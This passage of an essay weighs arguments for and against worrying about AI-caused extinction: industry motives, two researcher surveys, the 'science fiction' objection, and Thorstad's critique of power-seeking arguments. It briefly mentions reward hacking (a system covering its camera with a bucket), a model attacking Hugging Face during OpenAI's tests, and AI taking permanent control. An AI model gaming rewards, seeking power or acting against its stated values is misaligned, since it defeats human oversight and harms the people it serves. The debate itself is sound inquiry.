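It is also a large factual claim that people tend to make in passing. It may be true of the parent alone, but governments have slowed or restricted other technologies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball rightly objects to treating technical advance as a law of nature, even though he thinks fear of extinction is misplaced. When a company says somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it is describing a choice that it and its rivals are making.

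A treaty that removed only a hundredth of a 1% risk of human extinction would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so a government can't use futility as an excuse for not trying unless its efforts would make almost no difference.

### Who gains from saying it?

Ball offers the most developed version of the argument from motives. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Technology companies, he says, have drawn on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions other people can't understand. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, reporters assumed that those who build the technology must know best. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns this framing, not the probabilities.

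A week later, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied to people who think the warnings are meant to sell products, distract the public or get governments to shut out smaller rivals. He argues that experts with no company behind them are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His example is Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic but was discussing the risk in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander also argues that the warnings would be very stupid corporate plots.

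Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Alexander slightly overstates how independent his sources are. He says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Still, the evidence makes it very hard to believe that the warnings are a sales technique.

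Evidence that technology leaders are sincere doesn't fully answer Ball, because he thinks they have come to believe their own myth. The history of the warning is a stronger objection to his view. Ball himself names earlier sources of it, including Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Soares and Yudkowsky, none of whom ran an AI company. The industry may well have amplified the story and gained prestige from it, but outsiders had been telling it for years before the industry adopted it.

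If Ball were right about all of it, the parent would have a good reason not to believe in the danger merely because Anthropic's staff do, but no reason to think the danger unreal. A man who sells smoke alarms has a motive to exaggerate the risk of fire, so his customers should check his figures with the fire service, but his motive doesn't make fires less likely. Likewise, bad motives would discredit the staff's testimony without weakening any other evidence, including the arguments that Pinker and Alexander spent the autumn disputing.

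Marcus rejects the idea that humans might be gone by 2030, but before disagreeing with Coxon he defended him against false stories about his career and politics. He called it absurd to describe someone with over two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee. He then separated what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what people inside the companies believe, from speculation.

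### Two surveys of researchers

If company staff are suspect witnesses, one can ask researchers in general, and two large surveys appear to give opposite answers.

In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

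In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes the other survey, from University College London. Her team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, and Karanam answers the question in her title by saying that the survey "suggests not". Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.

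The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Imagine a hundred researchers who all think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe but worry most about misuse. Grace and colleagues would report that all of them put the danger at 10% or more, while the London team would report that none of them mentioned it. Karanam's survey shows which concerns researchers put first, but it can't show that they think the rest are unlikely or unimportant.

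The two teams grouped answers differently, which widened the gap. Grace and colleagues counted extinction and permanent disempowerment together, while the London team listed existential risk, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. These three total at most 8.4%, because some answers counted under more than one heading. That is about the same share as misinformation, though the share for misuse would also grow if the team merged its headings.

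People asked for a probability will usually give one even if they have never thought about the subject, and a researcher who has no idea may well write 10%. Open questions favour whatever has been in the news or the laboratory that week. Karanam's results are a good reason for journalists not to present AI researchers as preoccupied with extinction, but they don't support the claim that experts consider the risk nonsense.

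### "It's science fiction"

In 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a sceptical talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), on what he called "the idea that eats smart people". He noted that a computer taking over the world is a staple of science fiction, but so many people took the scenario seriously that he thought he had to take them seriously. He therefore set out the premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed, including that minds arise from ordinary physics, that nothing caps intelligence at the human level, and that an AI would redesign itself at the speed of electronics. Ten years later, evaluators try to measure this kind of self-improvement.

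Cegłowski began with an older fear that sounded like fiction. In 1945 somebody asked whether testing the atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The question was legitimate because nitrogen atoms can fuse and release energy. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

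People dropped that worry because of a calculation, not because it sounded like a pulp magazine story. No one can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, because we have no comparable laws for how such a system would behave. Without them, neither the people who worry about superintelligence nor those who dismiss the concern can prove their case.

Calling the concern "science fiction" doesn't show that it is false, or even that it deserves low priority. The label mostly expresses embarrassment at the subject, and it dismisses the concern as trivial without giving a reason. A better argument is that a story with many details is less likely than a story with few, though readers tend to think the opposite because detail makes a scene easy to picture. Pinker has good reason to be wary of an ending with a dozen engineered germs, a chemical trigger and drones that kill the survivors.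 That exact sequence is very unlikely, but it is only one example of how AI could do great harm, and the chance of great harm in some form is larger. Harford, who has no patience with numerical odds of doom, thinks the mainframe company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

### Rejecting an argument properly

One can reject the concern without dismissing it. The philosopher David Thorstad does so in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which could serve as a model. He quotes Carlsmith's six links and focuses on the idea that supports two of them, that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal and that most capable agents will therefore seek it.

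Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but its defenders mostly provide evidence for the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

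Thorstad then considers the best replies, including that engineers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One system rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such examples come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

That last piece of evidence is weak because a model's answer in conversation shows only that it can state the right reasons. It may not act on them when working on a task, as the attacks on Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests showed. But those attacks were also far from an attempt to rule the world, so the gap Thorstad identified remains. He concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

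Readers of his paper learn which step he doubts, why he doubts it and what evidence would change his mind, and they would learn none of this from someone who laughs at the subject. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the belief that superintelligence is imminent into a view about where AI is heading and a view about how fast it will get there. One can accept the direction and doubt the speed. He says that many very well-informed people take the whole outlook seriously, though it would be nice to dismiss it as the talk of charlatans.

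Gowers describes arguments as coming in layers. The bottom layer holds people's first thoughts about a subject, the next holds the standard replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would have to want to kill people, and that it isn't clear an AI can want anything. An obvious reply is that a chess program takes your queen whether or not it wants to. Some improved form of the objection may survive that reply, but someone who has never heard the reply isn't yet entitled to be confident in the objection.

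### When is it reasonable not to care?

People who worry about humanity's future can make the opposite mistake. A man who believes there is a 30% chance that everyone will die within five years may decide that his neighbour is callous because she talks only about her rent and her daughter's reading.

A parent who works two jobs for somebody else's sake and has no attention left for the distant future is nearly the opposite of callous, since a callous person is indifferent to what happens to others. She may also think extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still lie awake over next month's problems, because she can do something about those.

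Gowers admits that part of him resisted reading about the danger because he feared what it might require of him. He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. Many years earlier, people had told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and go on eating meat, so he never read it and went on eating meat. Fear of what the evidence might require is a poor reason for staying unconcerned, because someone who avoids the evidence can't find out whether they are wrong.

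But he had another excuse, since his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. A person who works seriously on one large problem doesn't owe equal effort to every other, and neither does a nurse who devotes herself to her patients. A careful sceptic who has followed the arguments and found them very weak can also put the subject aside with a clear conscience, provided he is willing to look again if the evidence changes.

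Unconcern becomes hard to defend when a person's position lets her influence how AI develops. An official who drafts rules for AI, or an engineer who trains the systems, can't say that the matter is too remote from daily life, because they work on it every day. Having a sick child would excuse either of them from work for a month, but not from considering the danger when they came back.

For everybody else, whether it is a mistake to dismiss the concern depends largely on which part of caring is missing. Feelings aren't under much control, and action takes time and money that people may owe to someone else, but granting that the people of 2126 would matter takes neither. If the parent tells her friend that she has no time this week to read a petition about AI, she has done nothing wrong. But her two jobs wouldn't excuse saying that it makes no difference what happens to the people the petition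 concerns.
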